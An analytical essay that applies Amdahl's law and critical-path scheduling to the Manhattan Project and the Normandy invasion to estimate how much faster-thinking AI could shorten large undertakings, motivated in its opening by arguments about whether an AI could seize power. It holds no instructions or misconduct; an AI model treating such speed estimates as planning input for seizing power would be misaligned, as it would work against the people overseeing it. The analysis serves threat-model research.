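# Planning time and execution time in large projects and military campaigns: how much could faster thinking save?

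## What counts as planning and what counts as execution

Large projects such as bridges, invasions and vaccine programmes usually involve both designing something and carrying out the design, and their records often separate the two. Planning time is the part of a schedule that those records label planning, analysis or design, and execution time is the part people spend building, moving, producing, testing or fighting.

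If an AI thinks 100 times faster than people, how much sooner it can finish a large undertaking depends partly on the ratio of planning time to execution time. Some arguments about whether an AI could seize power rest on how much time it would save. The figure of 100 is the upper end of a forecast in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei describes a future AI that takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, but notes that the response time of the physical world may slow it down. Past projects offer one way to estimate by how much, but only if the time recorded as "planning" is time that faster thinking would shorten.

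### Amdahl's law

The usual formula for this problem comes from computing. In the 1960s computer designers disagreed about whether to keep improving the single processor or to connect many processors to share the work. Amdahl (1967), writing from IBM, argued for the single processor. About 40% of the instructions executed in production runs were for data housekeeping, which looked sequential, so extra processors could not share it. Amdahl thought a dedicated system might halve the housekeeping but was unlikely to cut it to a third. Halving it leaves 20% of the original work, so a machine that did everything else instantly would be only five times faster. Amdahl put the limit at five to seven times.

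His paper contains no equation. Hill and Marty (2007), in *Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era*, give the modern version, which covers any improvement to any part of a job:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here, p is the accelerable share, the fraction of a project's total duration that faster thinking could shorten with all else unchanged, and s is the gain in thinking speed. As s grows, the term p/s approaches zero and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − p). This limit is the speed-up ceiling, which the project would reach if the accelerable part of the work took no time.

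Suppose for now that a ten-month project consists of three months of planning followed by seven months of execution, and that all the planning can be accelerated. If an AI plans 100 times faster than people (s = 100), the planning takes 0.03 months and the project takes 7.03 months, a speed-up of 1.42. The maximum speed-up, if planning took no time at all, is 10/7, or 1.43. An AI only 10 times faster than people would finish the project in 7.3 months, so going from 10 to 100 times faster saves about eight days.

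| Accelerable share | Speed-up at s = 10 | Speed-up at s = 100 | Speed-up ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 30% | 1.37 | 1.42 | 1.43 |
| 50% | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.26 | 9.17 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.17 | 50.3 | 100 |

Unless p, the share of the work that can be accelerated, is very high, the overall speedup depends almost entirely on p and hardly at all on the exact speed of the thinker. Unfortunately, people tend to guess p. Duraisamy, in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, supposes that AI could address perhaps 30% of what holds up commercial aviation, which would limit the overall speedup to about 1.4 times, and perhaps 90% of what holds up pure mathematics, which would limit it to 10 times. Duraisamy offers these figures as illustrations and warns that the bottlenecks depend on one another, so a breakthrough in one could change the size of the rest.

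An older objection to Amdahl's formula is that it holds the job fixed. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, reported speed-ups of 1,016 to 1,021 on a 1,024-processor machine at Sandia National Laboratories, for programs in which 0.4 to 0.8% of the work was serial. Amdahl's formula would have allowed about 110 to 200. Both calculations were correct, but Gustafson had let the problems grow with the machine, because people with a bigger computer generally run a finer simulation rather than the same one sooner. The serial part of the work did not grow with the rest.

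An AI that could write the three-month plan in a day might instead spend a week comparing thousands of plans and choose one that takes five months to carry out rather than seven. The definition of the accelerable share excludes this saving because it keeps all else unchanged, so the ceiling of 1.43 applies only to the speedup from getting the same plan sooner.

Faster thinking is also different from more thinkers. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies Amdahl's formula to people working with AI agents, and treats human thinking about whatever is new in the task as the part that adding agents does not speed up. If an AI replaced all the human thinking, the part left to limit the project would be everything in it that is not thinking.

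### The critical path and overlap

The phases of a large project usually overlap, but Amdahl's formula assumes that each one starts when the previous one ends. Suppose the ten-month project is a small factory that needs a custom-built transformer, which takes the manufacturer nine months to deliver. The planners spend a month settling the transformer's specification and then order it. They spend two more months designing the rest of the factory while the manufacturer works, and the builders then need seven months. The transformer arrives at the end of month ten, just as the building is ready for it.

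The records still show three months of planning out of ten. But if planning took no time, the transformer order would go out on the first day, and the builders would finish after seven months and wait two more for the transformer to arrive. The project would take nine months, so instant planning would save one month, a speed-up of 1.11. The accelerable share is 10% rather than the 30% recorded as planning.

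The difference arises because planning and execution overlap. Schedulers account for this by finding the critical path, the longest chain of dependent steps, which sets the earliest possible finish. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, asks agencies to identify this path in their schedules. Its *Ten Best Practices* also covers total float, the time a step can slip before the finish date slips too. In the factory example, two chains each take ten months, one through the transformer and the other through the design and building work. The last two months of design therefore have no float, and a week's delay there would delay the opening by a week. Shortening them alone would not bring the opening forward, because the factory would still have to wait for the transformer. Speeding up a step can help only if it is on a critical path, and even then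 a parallel chain may cancel the gain.

The critical path method came from a collaboration between the chemical company DuPont and the computer maker Remington Rand. *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling* (Kelley and Walker, 1959) describes its first live test, on a $10 million chemical plant. A team of six engineers broke the construction into 393 jobs and listed 156 design and delivery items that jobs had to wait for. Only about 10% of the jobs and seven of the 156 items turned out to be critical. DuPont's ordinary schedulers had drawn up their own list of critical deliveries, and it missed three of the seven. Since experienced people working on the project misjudged what was holding it up, a historian working from a summary chronology should expect to misjudge it too.

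Two further details of the method apply to the historical cases. Kelley and Walker count waiting as a job. If work cannot start until materials, plans or an authorisation of funds arrive, the wait goes on the diagram with its own duration. They also give every job a "crash duration", the shortest time in which anyone could do it at any price. Faster thinking would shorten the crash duration of planning but barely change that of pouring a foundation.

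The same test gives a small example of how better analysis can shorten execution, an effect that Amdahl's formula leaves out. The computed schedule was two months shorter than the authorised one at no extra cost, and a further two months could be cut for 1% more in variable direct cost, because only the few critical jobs needed hurrying. Kelley and Walker suggest that the first two months may have been error or padding in the old estimates, and DuPont did not run the construction by the new schedule, so these savings were only calculated.

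Overlap between tasks can also mean that a speed-up saves no time overall. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI in chip design, calculates that if writing a candidate design takes 20% of the time in a serial workflow, doing it 20 times faster speeds up the whole by a factor of only 1.235. It points out that real workflows are not serial, and that faster writing may save no elapsed time if the design would have been ready before a mandatory review anyway.

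### Thinking, physical and institutional time

Planning often involves more than thought, which the example so far has ignored, and the labels in the records are too coarse to show the difference. Thinking time is time when only analysis, design or decisions by the people doing the work hold up the project. Physical time is set by materials, transport, construction, biology, weather or combat. Institutional time is spent waiting for approval, funding, agreement, land or law. An official who reads an application is also thinking, but this counts as institutional time because faster thinking by the applicant does not make the official read faster.

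A phase called planning can contain all three. In the simple version of the ten-month project, with no transformer, the engineers might spend half a month of the three planning months on calculations, a month and a half waiting for a crew to drill test holes, and another month waiting for a permit. Only the half month is thinking time, so the accelerable share is 5% and the ceiling drops from 1.43 to 1.05.

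The planning share can also understate how much time faster thinking could save, because execution includes thinking. Builders stop while an engineer redesigns a footing, or a test fails and nobody can continue until someone works out why. If pauses like these took up one of the seven months of execution, faster thinking could remove that month too.

In biomedical research, the estimated time saved depends heavily on which work is classed as cognitive and which as physical. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) models a 36-month project with 24 months of cognitive work and 12 of physical work. Speeding up the cognitive work 100 times shortens the project to 12.2 months, making it about three times faster. The paper also surveys eight senior researchers about projects they had led, which took 72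 months on average, with 73% of that time spent on cognitive work. By Amdahl's formula, faster cognitive work could speed up such a project by at most 3.7 times.

But Hebenstreit and colleagues' "cognitive" category covers every task except carrying out the experiments, including ethics approval and publication. Much of that is institutional time. They cite 50 to 138 days for ethics approval and 17 weeks for peer review, in which a reviewer spends about six hours per round. Making the reviewer 100 times faster would save most of a working day out of the 17 weeks. The researchers named publication among their three most time-consuming tasks, so the 73% must overstate thinking time considerably.

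In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman applies the same law to the same field and supposes that literature review and hypothesis generation take 5% of a project. Doing them a hundred times faster would save less than 5% of the total time. The two estimates of p differ by a factor of almost fifteen, mostly because they count different activities. Blekhman's 5% leaves out data analysis, interpretation and writing, all of which a faster thinker would shorten, while the other figure includes time in the journal's queue. The true share of thinking time presumably lies between the two, but neither source measures it.

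Engineering design has a similar problem. *Value Stream Analysis and Mapping*, on product development in the US aerospace industry, cites a finding that in many development efforts as little as 5% of the total time adds value, and that for most of the rest nobody is working on the task. Murman (2008) reported in a lecture that 62% of engineering tasks at one company were idle at any given moment. How much time faster thinking would save in such a firm depends on why the tasks were idle. If a drawing is waiting because its engineer is busy with three others, a faster engineer would get to it sooner, but would not shorten the wait for a signature or a test result. The percentages do not separate these cases, and they include idle tasks that were not on the critical path.

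### Choosing the start and end dates

Even if all the time is sorted perfectly, planning's share of the same work depends on when the project is said to begin and end. Suppose the sponsors of the ten-month project had spent two years looking for money before any planning started. If the count starts at the first proposal, the project took 34 months, the three months of planning are 9% of it, and the ceiling is 1.10. If the count starts on the first day of construction, planning is 0% and there is no planning to speed up. If the count starts with planning but stops when the first half of the factory opens, after four months of building, planning takes up three months of seven and the ceiling rises to 1.75.

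Real accounts make such choices all the time, often for good practical reasons. The analysis of the DuPont plant began once about 30% of the design was complete and the company had authorised the money, because the order of construction steps was easier to see than that of design and procurement. That was sensible for a first test, but it left out the early design. More recently, Blekhman describes a start-up called Capable that announced it could go from AI drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. The company had obtained approval for its animal protocols beforehand and kept veterinarians on standby. The time these arrangements took fell before the 24 hours began, and one approval could serve many later experiments.

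The right start and end dates for a project depend on the purpose of the comparison. For a question about faster thinking, it is natural to start counting when someone with the means to act decides to pursue the goal, and to stop when the goal is achieved. Records don't always give these dates. The most important thing is to state which dates are used and to use the same kind for every project compared.

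Another mistake is to treat a stage's share of money or labour as its share of time, which often isn't recorded. Suppose five people plan the ten-month project for three months and 200 people build it for seven. Planning then takes 30% of the time but only 15 of the 1,415 person-months, about 1% of the labour. Using the labour share in Amdahl's formula would give a maximum speedup of 1.01 instead of 1.43. The difference is even larger in peer review, where a few hours of work are spread over months. The same caution applies to the Manhattan Project, because its familiar breakdown is by cost.

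### Base rates and reference classes

A base rate is the frequency or typical value of something in past cases, used as a starting estimate for a new one. Those past cases are called the reference class. If planning took 40% of the time in a typical large project, 40% would be a base rate for the planning share of the next one, and a first guess at the ceiling on the speedup from faster planning would be 1.67 times. Such guesses are a useful check on stories about how a particular project might go, because it is easy to leave out delays such as waiting for a permit or a late delivery.

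Choosing a class is difficult because any project belongs to many. Developing a vaccine in an emergency is a vaccine project, a government-funded crash programme and a manufacturing project, and the typical planning share may differ in each class. Famous projects make a poor class because people remember some of them, such as the Manhattan Project, partly for their speed. It also isn't obvious that any class of human projects is the right one for an undertaking run by an AI.

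Averaging the cases also takes care, because the ceiling does not rise in proportion to the accelerable share. Suppose two projects take equally long, and the accelerable share is 10% in one and 90% in the other. Their ceilings are 1.11 and 10, which average about 5.6, almost entirely because of the second project. Their average share is 50%, which gives a ceiling of 2. For someone who has to finish both projects one after the other, 2 is the right figure, because instant thinking would halve the total time.

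## The Manhattan Project, 1939–1945

The Manhattan Project was the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, with British help. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr brought news of nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, to New York on 16 January 1939. The United States dropped the first bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, just over six and a half years later.

In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), the Oxford researcher Toby Ord divides this time into about half a year with no serious government involvement, three years of minor commitment and three years of major commitment. Counted by date, the periods lasted about nine, 35 and 35 months. The first ended in October 1939, when a federal Uranium Committee first met, and the second in September 1942, when the Army put Leslie Groves in charge and the project got a high priority for scarce materials.

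If everything before Groves took charge counts as planning, planning took 44 of the 79 months, or 56%, and faster thinking could have sped up the project by a factor of at most about 2.3. But for much of those 44 months, nobody was waiting for a calculation.

### Before September 1942

Some of the most important thinking took very little time. Once physicists knew about fission, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each saw within about a week that it might produce a chain reaction. In early 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, worked out that a uranium bomb could be small enough to be practical. They apparently wrote their memorandum in a few days (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, 2026).

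Funding came more slowly. On 1 November 1939 the Uranium Committee recommended that the government buy graphite and uranium oxide immediately, but the first $6,000 did not arrive until February 1940. The Department of Energy's official history, *Manhattan Project 2010* (2010), gives these dates. Private foundations paid for most of the research in 1939 and 1940. Over the three years of minor commitment the government spent $15 million, by Ord's count, and in the next three years more than a hundred times as much.

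The best-known delay concerns the MAUD report, a British study of July 1941 that found a uranium bomb was feasible and might be ready in about two years. In Ord's account, the chairman of the Uranium Committee, Lyman Briggs, filed the report away and kept it from the American scientists for five months, until the physicist Mark Oliphant flew over from Britain to find out why nobody had responded. According to the Department of Energy, however, Vannevar Bush, who by then ran the government's wartime science office, and his colleague James Conant received a draft in July and set to work on it at once. Bush took the British findings to President Roosevelt on 9 October.

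Both accounts could be true, since Bush could act on a report that his scientists had not seen. Either way, the neglect of the report delayed the project by months rather than years. On 27 November, Bush sent Roosevelt an American review confirming the British conclusions, and Roosevelt's written approval is dated 19 January 1942. By then Bush had reorganised the programme and appointed its new leaders, so the wait for approval caused very little further delay.

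More time is at stake in the question of why the Americans needed the British to tell them. Ord says that for two years the US programme considered only bombs that would have fizzled because they used slow neutrons (neutrons are the particles that split the atoms). If he is right, a missing idea held the project up, and the delay counts as thinking time. But according to the Department of Energy, American physicists already knew by 1940 that a bomb would need fast neutrons. They could not test whether the idea would work because they lacked enriched uranium, which contains more of the rare isotope uranium-235. In that case, the delay would count as physical time.

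On balance, the evidence supports Ord. Frisch and Peierls got their answer by calculation, so a sample was not essential. An American scientific review in May 1941 still discussed bombs only in terms of slow neutrons. But the right calculation might not have brought in the money by itself. Britain had it in early 1940 but lacked the industry to build a bomb during the war. The US had it by the autumn of 1941, but the large sums came only after Pearl Harbor.

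Experiments took time too. It took physicists at Columbia and Minnesota until March 1940 to show which isotope of uranium was splitting. Glenn Seaborg's group at Berkeley identified plutonium, the other possible bomb material, in February 1941 and by May had measured how readily it splits. Fermi's first working reactor used 400 tons of graphite, and shortages of graphite and uranium delayed it until December 1942. Faster thinking would not have shortened these waits much, although earlier funding would have.

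Popp and colleagues describe the whole period as roughly three years of intensive basic research, done largely on the initiative of small groups. They similarly think that a well-organised and well-funded programme could have finished this research in much less time. Their main example, the memorandum that took a few days, shows how quickly the crucial thinking was done, but not how long the experiments would have taken with enough money.

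By the spring of 1942 money no longer limited the project. In May the scientific committee recommended pursuing all four competing ways of producing bomb material because it could not tell which was best. More deliberation would probably not have helped, because the uncertainties were about whether machines that nobody had built would work. The Army then took over and lost a summer, as Colonel James Marshall, the first officer in charge, put off buying the production site in Tennessee pending further study, despite pressure from the scientists. Groves took charge on 17 September and moved to acquire the site within two days.

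### Insight and grind

Ord places the work on a continuum from "insight", the sudden progress that very talented people can make, to "grind", the steady progress that comes from large amounts of money or less skilled labour. These correspond only loosely to thinking time and physical time, because a good deal of grind is mental. Much of the work at Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory in New Mexico, consisted of tedious measurement and calculation, and a faster thinker would at least have finished the calculation sooner.

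Delays caused by a missing idea are harder to classify, because the projects that lacked the idea were often not looking for it. Soviet physicists assumed that the uranium in a reactor should be evenly mixed with the material that slows its neutrons. In 1940 they concluded that such a reactor would need enriched uranium, so building one seemed infeasible. In 1943 spies reported that the Americans and British were using natural uranium, and the Soviet physicists found a better arrangement almost immediately. The mistake had delayed them by about three years, although correcting it took hardly any thought once they had a reason to look.

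The German programme made a related mistake and first tried the better arrangement in February 1945, a few weeks before Allied troops arrived. It had also measured the quality of graphite wrongly, perhaps because its samples were impure. It therefore depended on the alternative, heavy water, which was scarce and came from a Norwegian plant that the Allies kept sabotaging. The British made the same error with graphite until the Americans corrected them. Thinking alone would not have fixed the graphite error, since someone had to repeat the measurement, but that would have been a small job.

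One of Ord's cases is the centrifuge, a spinning machine for enriching uranium. The Americans dropped it in November 1942 after parts of the test model kept failing. After the war, small teams used existing engineering techniques to build working centrifuges that were about 50 times as efficient as the other methods. Ord attributes the wartime failure to teams settling on a basic design too soon and then only adjusting it.

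If the Soviet physicists had thought 100 times faster but kept the same assumption, they would have reached the same wrong conclusion in a few days. They would have saved the three years only if they had used some of the spare time to recheck their assumptions. People under pressure rarely do this, and faster thinking would leave them more time for it. Still, that gain would come from a better plan, so most of it falls outside the accelerable share. The American delay over fast neutrons is harder to classify, because the missing idea may have been what kept the programme from getting funded.

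Scientists were also scarce. Ord thinks no country could have found many more first-rate ones during the war, whatever it paid. Where work had to wait for a few people, making those people faster would have shortened the wait.

### Three sites at once

After September 1942 the project ran at three main sites. Oak Ridge in Tennessee enriched uranium, Hanford in Washington State made plutonium, and Los Alamos designed the weapons. Planning and execution overlapped almost completely. The physicist Henry Smyth writes in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the government's public account, that the plutonium plant had to be designed and built while the research was still under way. As a result, a large share of the research done between late 1942 and late 1944 was of no use for its original purpose.

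Groves's committee made the most drastic cut to the schedule on 12 November 1942, when it decided to skip the pilot plants. A company normally builds a small plant to test a new process, fixes what goes wrong, and then builds the full-sized one. The committee took three unproven processes straight to full scale: gaseous diffusion and electromagnetic separation, both for enriching uranium, and reactors for making plutonium. The plutonium side got a pilot of sorts, the X-10 reactor at Oak Ridge, but it started up in November 1943, when work on the full-scale plant at Hanford was already under way.

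| Plant | Main design decision | Construction began | Start-up | First useful output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y-12, electromagnetic separation | Design settled 17 March 1943 | 18 February 1943 | November 1943 | Uranium samples, end of February 1944 |
| K-25, gaseous diffusion | Cut back in late summer 1943 | Power plant June 1943, main building September 1943 | January 1945 | Feed for Y-12, early 1945 |
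| S-50, thermal diffusion | Based on a Navy plant, 1944 | Mid-1944 | Winter 1944–45 | Feed for Y-12, early 1945 |
| X-10, pilot reactor | Specified in early 1943 | February 1943 | 4 November 1943 | Plutonium samples, spring 1944 |
| B Reactor, Hanford | Water cooling chosen in late February 1943 | June to October 1943, depending on the source | 26 September 1944 | First plutonium shipped, February 1945 |

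At Y-12 the contractors broke ground a month before they had settled the design. Construction then moved faster than the engineers could produce blueprints, which is the kind of delay faster thinking would remove. Shortages of materials and equipment were worse. The magnets needed so much copper that the Army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury to use instead. The Department of Energy considers the persistent shortages of electronic tubes, generators and other equipment the most serious threat to Groves's deadline.

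Skipping the pilot stage led to problems at start-up. Tanks leaked and shifted out of line, welds failed, and rust and sediment in the cooling oil shorted out the magnet coils. Groves shut the first unit down on 15 December 1943 and sent the coils back to the manufacturer for cleaning. The first four units did not run together until April 1944, four months late. A very fast and careful engineer might have foreseen the dirty oil, but would still have had to wait for clean coils. Skipping the pilot plant still saved time overall if one would have taken more than four months, which seems likely for a plant of this kind.

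K-25 depended on a metal barrier with millions of microscopic holes, and for two years nobody could make one good enough. According to Popp and colleagues, this delayed the first gas until January 1945. The theory was sound, and the search consisted mostly of making and testing samples. Better analysis could presumably have reduced the number of failed attempts, but the records don't show by how much.

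The S-50 thermal diffusion plant is the clearest example of an idea that came late. Philip Abelson, a physicist working for the Navy, had been developing thermal diffusion since 1940, but the Manhattan Project had passed it over because it could not enrich uranium far enough. In April 1944 Oppenheimer suggested using it for only the first small step of enrichment and feeding the result into Y-12. Groves gave the contractor ninety days to get a plant running. According to Ord, chaining the different processes together greatly improved efficiency. There was no physical obstacle to having this idea a year earlier, though the project would have had to find steam for the plant, which in 1944 came from K-25's new power station.

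A group in Chicago began designing the production reactor later built at Hanford in June 1942. The engineers considered helium, water and liquid metal for cooling, and in October Groves told them to decide within a week, arguing that a wrong decision was better than none. They chose helium, then changed to water in February 1943, after Fermi's experimental reactor performed better than anyone had expected. For most of that design period, therefore, the engineers were also waiting for an experiment, which could not run until enough graphite and uranium arrived.

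Sources disagree about when construction began on B Reactor, the first reactor at Hanford. The American Society of Civil Engineers, in *Hanford B Reactor*, gives 7 June 1943. Hanford Site's *B Reactor* and the Department of Energy's *The B Reactor National Historic Landmark* (2020) give October 1943. None of them specifies which work began then. According to the Department of Energy's longer history, workers broke ground for the reactor's water plant on 27 August 1943 and began the reactor itself in February 1944. The June date may refer to the first work on the surrounding area and the October date to the reactor building, but this is a guess.

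Construction up to start-up took between about eight and nearly sixteen months, depending on when construction is taken to have begun. That choice has a large effect on the planning share. Design began in June 1942, and the first plutonium was shipped 32 months later, in February 1945. If planning means everything before construction, it took 12 of those months (38%) by the earliest date and 20 (63%) by the latest.

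The last stage was almost entirely physical work. Workers finished the base and shield by mid-May 1944, then spent another month placing the graphite and the top shield, and two more on wiring and pipes. After start-up in September, more than four months passed before the first plutonium left for Los Alamos. The reactor shut down temporarily because xenon, a fission product, was absorbing its neutrons. The uranium then had to stay in the reactor long enough to form plutonium, and then go through a chemical plant that workers finished only in December.

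Labour was a constraint throughout. Recruiters interviewed about 262,000 people for Hanford and hired more than 94,000 to keep an average of about 22,000 at work. In the summer of 1943 DuPont, the contractor, stopped work on the chemical plants because it was short of both workers and final blueprints. The missing blueprints may be another case of thinking delaying the work, but finishing them sooner would not have supplied the workers.

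Institutional time was close to zero. The government took the land by compulsory purchase and gave some residents only 30 days to leave, according to the National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?*. When Hanford landowners went to court over the price, the Army settled to save time. Secrecy kept ordinary politics out of the decisions. Few projects are treated this way, so the small share of these three years taken up by institutional time is a poor guide to other cases.

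### Fissile material or weapon design

Each bomb needed a design and enough fissile material, either enriched uranium or plutonium. For the uranium bomb, the material was on the critical path. The design was relatively simple, and in August 1944 Groves told the Army's chief of staff that a bomb would be ready by 1 August 1945. The Army used it on 6 August. Popp and colleagues estimate that Oak Ridge had made enough uranium for one bomb by about the middle of that month. Making enough for a second would have taken roughly two more months. Even if Los Alamos had designed the weapon in an afternoon, the bomb would still have had to wait for uranium from Oak Ridge.

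Estimates of how much material a bomb would require kept rising. In 1942 Oppenheimer's group in Berkeley doubled the figure from six months before, and in July 1943 Los Alamos warned that a bomb would need three times as much as earlier estimates. Groves responded by doubling the size of Y-12. A better early estimate might have led him to build the larger plant from the start, but the estimates depended partly on measurements that nobody had yet made.

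The plutonium bomb is a less clear case. Los Alamos had planned to use similar designs for uranium and plutonium. Then samples from the X-10 reactor showed that the design would not work for plutonium, and on 17 July 1944 the laboratory abandoned it for implosion, a much harder approach still in early development. It tested the new design on 16 July 1945, one day short of a year later.

Designing the weapon instantly would have saved weeks, or perhaps a month or two, of that year, because the project would then have had to wait for plutonium. Hanford's second and third reactors started in December 1944 and February 1945, and the National Park Service says there was not enough material for the first bombs until mid-1945. The weapon design was finished at about the same time.

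The laboratory might have made the switch earlier, since Seaborg had warned about the problem, but it could not confirm the problem until the first samples of reactor-made plutonium reached Los Alamos in the spring of 1944. Ord suggests that if the scientists had foreseen the difficulty accurately from the start, they might have given up on plutonium altogether, so better foresight could have slowed the project.

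The two bombs were alternatives, so the project was easier to accelerate than the factory with the late transformer, which needed both of its chains to finish. Any saving on the faster route would have brought the first bomb forward, even without any saving on the other. Ord is struck that the two routes ended with bombs dropped only three days apart, and attributes this partly to good timetabling, since managers could put more money into whichever route was falling behind. The coincidence is somewhat weaker than those dates suggest, because the plutonium design was tested three weeks before Hiroshima.

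### Costs and labour

According to Ord, all the scientific work on the Manhattan Project made up 8% of the cost, half of it at Los Alamos and half in other research. He puts construction at about two thirds of the spending and operation at one third. *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) gives 73% for "plant" and finds that about 80% of the money went to the facilities for making fissile material. Wellerstein uses these figures to argue that the bomb should be seen as more an industrial project than a scientific one, a view Oppenheimer also expressed to Congress in 1945.

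This is convincing as a description of where the effort went, but the 8% is a share of spending, not time. The 44 months before Groves took charge made up 56% of the project's duration but less than 1% of its spending, so any delay caused by thinking in those years barely shows in the accounts. Ord similarly argues that because scientists were cheap to hire, the cost of the parts that needed insight understates how hard they were.

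The error can also go the other way. Most scientists at Los Alamos in 1944 were working while the plants were still being built, so a month of their work did not necessarily delay the bomb by a month. The K-25 plant alone took more than a quarter of the money but produced nothing for most of the project, and not all of that spending corresponded to time spent waiting for the first bomb.

The accounting categories don't separate thinking from building. In the figures Wellerstein reproduces, 91% of "research and development" spending counts as plant rather than operations, as does half of the spending on Los Alamos. The original accounts don't define either term, but Wellerstein's best guess is that "plant" covers construction and other one-off costs.

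The labour figures have the same weakness. The project took about 220,000 person-years, two thirds of them in construction, and employed around 125,000 people at its peak in June 1944. Perhaps half a million people worked on it at some point, of whom 6,000 to 10,000, or 1 to 2%, were scientists.

### Estimates of the accelerable share

Nobody recorded how long thinking delayed the project, so any estimate rests on judgement about the episodes above. The low and high figures below are rough and show how far reasonable readings of the same history can differ.

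Faster thinking might have saved between two and 12 months of the project's last 35. The low estimate assumes that the technical debates of late 1942 mostly ran alongside site preparation and Fermi's experiment, that repairs rather than diagnosis took up most of the delay at Y-12, and that the supply of fissile material determined when both bombs were ready. The high estimate counts all five months between Groves's appointment and the ground-breaking at Y-12, all four months of that plant's late start, and another three for later redesigns and missing blueprints.

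For the 44 months before that, the low estimate of thinking time is four months, which covers the key calculations and some of the scientific reviews. The high estimate is 30 months, made up of the two years without the fast-neutron idea and six months for the 1941 reviews and the 1942 comparison of production methods.

| Clock | Low estimate | Speed-up ceiling | High estimate | Speed-up ceiling |
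|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the news of fission (79 months) | 6 months, 8% | 1.08 | 42 months, 53% | 2.1 |
| From Groves's appointment (35 months) | 2 months, 6% | 1.06 | 12 months, 34% | 1.5 |

The high estimate on the longer clock would put the first bomb in February 1942, which is hard to believe. Roosevelt would have had to give the project its full budget and priority in about March 1940, when the country was at peace and Pearl Harbor was 21 months away. A perfect calculation in 1939 might have persuaded him to spend more than $6,000, but probably not $2 billion.

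## The Normandy invasion, 1943–1944

On 6 June 1944 American, British and Canadian troops crossed the English Channel and landed in Normandy, in German-occupied France. The landings began Operation Overlord, the main Allied attack on Germany from the west. The British general Frederick Morgan led the staff that first planned it. The staff was called COSSAC after his title, Chief of Staff to the Supreme Allied Commander, although there was no supreme commander yet. His senior officers first met on 17 April 1943 and submitted an outline plan on 15 July.

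The outline plan took 89 of the 416 days between that meeting and the landing, or 21%. If planning alone had held up the invasion during those 89 days, instant planning would have brought the landing forward to 9 March 1944, a speed-up of 1.27. But the Allies did much of their planning after July 1943, and it was mostly other things that held up the invasion.

### The plan from April 1943 to March 1944

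In *Outline OVERLORD*, a chapter of the US Army's official history, Gordon Harrison writes that COSSAC turned its main effort to the invasion only at the beginning of June. Until then it had been organising itself and working on a scheme to deceive the Germans. Writing the outline plan therefore took about six weeks, half of the 89 days.

At a conference in Washington in May, the Combined Chiefs of Staff, the British and American service chiefs who directed the war together, had already chosen a target date of 1 May 1944 and allotted 4,504 landing ships and craft. COSSAC only had to work out whether an invasion was possible on that date with those ships, and it proposed landing three divisions near Caen. Harrison calls the plan "a plan for planning, not a plan for action", since nobody could have issued orders from it.

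The Combined Chiefs approved the plan at Quebec on 15 August, according to *The Development of the Plan for Invading North-West Europe, 1940-1944*, a chapter of C. P. Stacey's official history of the Canadian Army. Detailed planning should have come next, but that was a job for the commanders who would lead the invasion, and President Roosevelt did not choose Dwight Eisenhower as supreme commander until December. Bernard Montgomery, who was to command the ground troops in the landing, first saw the plan on 1 January 1944 and immediately told Churchill that the front was too narrow. Eisenhower agreed. They widened the front to about fifty miles of coast and raised the landing force to five divisions by sea and, eventually, three by air.

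After that the planning went quickly. Montgomery and the naval and air commanders issued a joint plan on 1 February, 29 days after COSSAC's officers had briefed him in London. The American army issued its plan on 25 February and the British army on 20 March, according to *Overlord Revised*, a later chapter of Harrison's history.

If planning continued until 20 March, it took 338 of the 416 days, or 81%, and the speed-up ceiling rises from 1.27 to 5.3. Taken literally, instant planning would have let the Allies land on 4 July 1943, when there was one American division in Britain.

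### The build-up of troops

The Americans called the transfer of their forces to Britain BOLERO. It started almost from scratch in early 1943, because the invasion of North Africa the previous autumn had taken more than 150,000 American troops out of Britain.

| Date | US troops in Britain | State of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| End of February 1943 | 107,801 | COSSAC does not yet exist |
| End of August 1943 | 278,742 | Outline plan approved |
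| End of December 1943 | 773,753 | Supreme commander just appointed |
| End of March 1944 | 1,199,077 | Both army plans issued |
| 31 May 1944 | 1,526,965 | Troops about to embark |

Two weeks after the Quebec approval, only 18% of the final force was in Britain. Roland Ruppenthal describes how the rest got there in *The Completion of BOLERO*, part of the US Army's history of its supply services. Two British liners, the *Queen Mary* and the *Queen Elizabeth*, transported nearly 425,000 of these troops. Each carried 15,000 men at a time and could make three round trips a month.

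Supplies were harder to move than people. Until December 1943 Britain had a low priority for American equipment, so ships brought less than the ports could have handled. When larger shipments began to arrive, the ports and railways could not keep up. Clearing a single convoy in March 1944 took 75 special trains. In May the British would unload no more than 120 American cargo ships, and 35 to 40 more arrived than there were berths for. Eisenhower appealed to Churchill less than three weeks before the landing, and the British agreed to delay 500,000 tons of their own imports.

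The number of troops did not determine the date. At Quebec the Combined Chiefs had aimed to have 1,416,900 Americans in Britain by 1 May 1944, and 1,422,276 were there at the end of April, in time for the original target date. Supplies were less certain. The ports managed April's record shipments mainly because the postponement eased the pressure on them, so an invasion in early May would have had less equipment behind it.

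### The landing-craft shortage

The Allies needed landing craft to put these troops ashore. The most important were the LST, an ocean-going ship that could run up onto a beach and unload tanks, and the LCT, a smaller craft that did the same. Churchill complained that the future of Britain and the United States depended on "some god-dammed things called LST's".

The American building programme of 1942 ended in February 1943 with a record output of 106,146 tons. Production then fell to about 60,000 tons a month because the navy needed the same shipyards, steel and engines for escort ships to fight German submarines. Output could not recover quickly because the yards first had to finish or cancel other ships. In August 1943 planners reported that any increase would probably not be felt before 1 April 1944, according to Harrison's chapter *OVERLORD in the Balance*. Meanwhile, about a quarter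 of the 648 LCTs COSSAC had counted on had gone to other duties or would have to carry guns and rockets instead of troops and vehicles.

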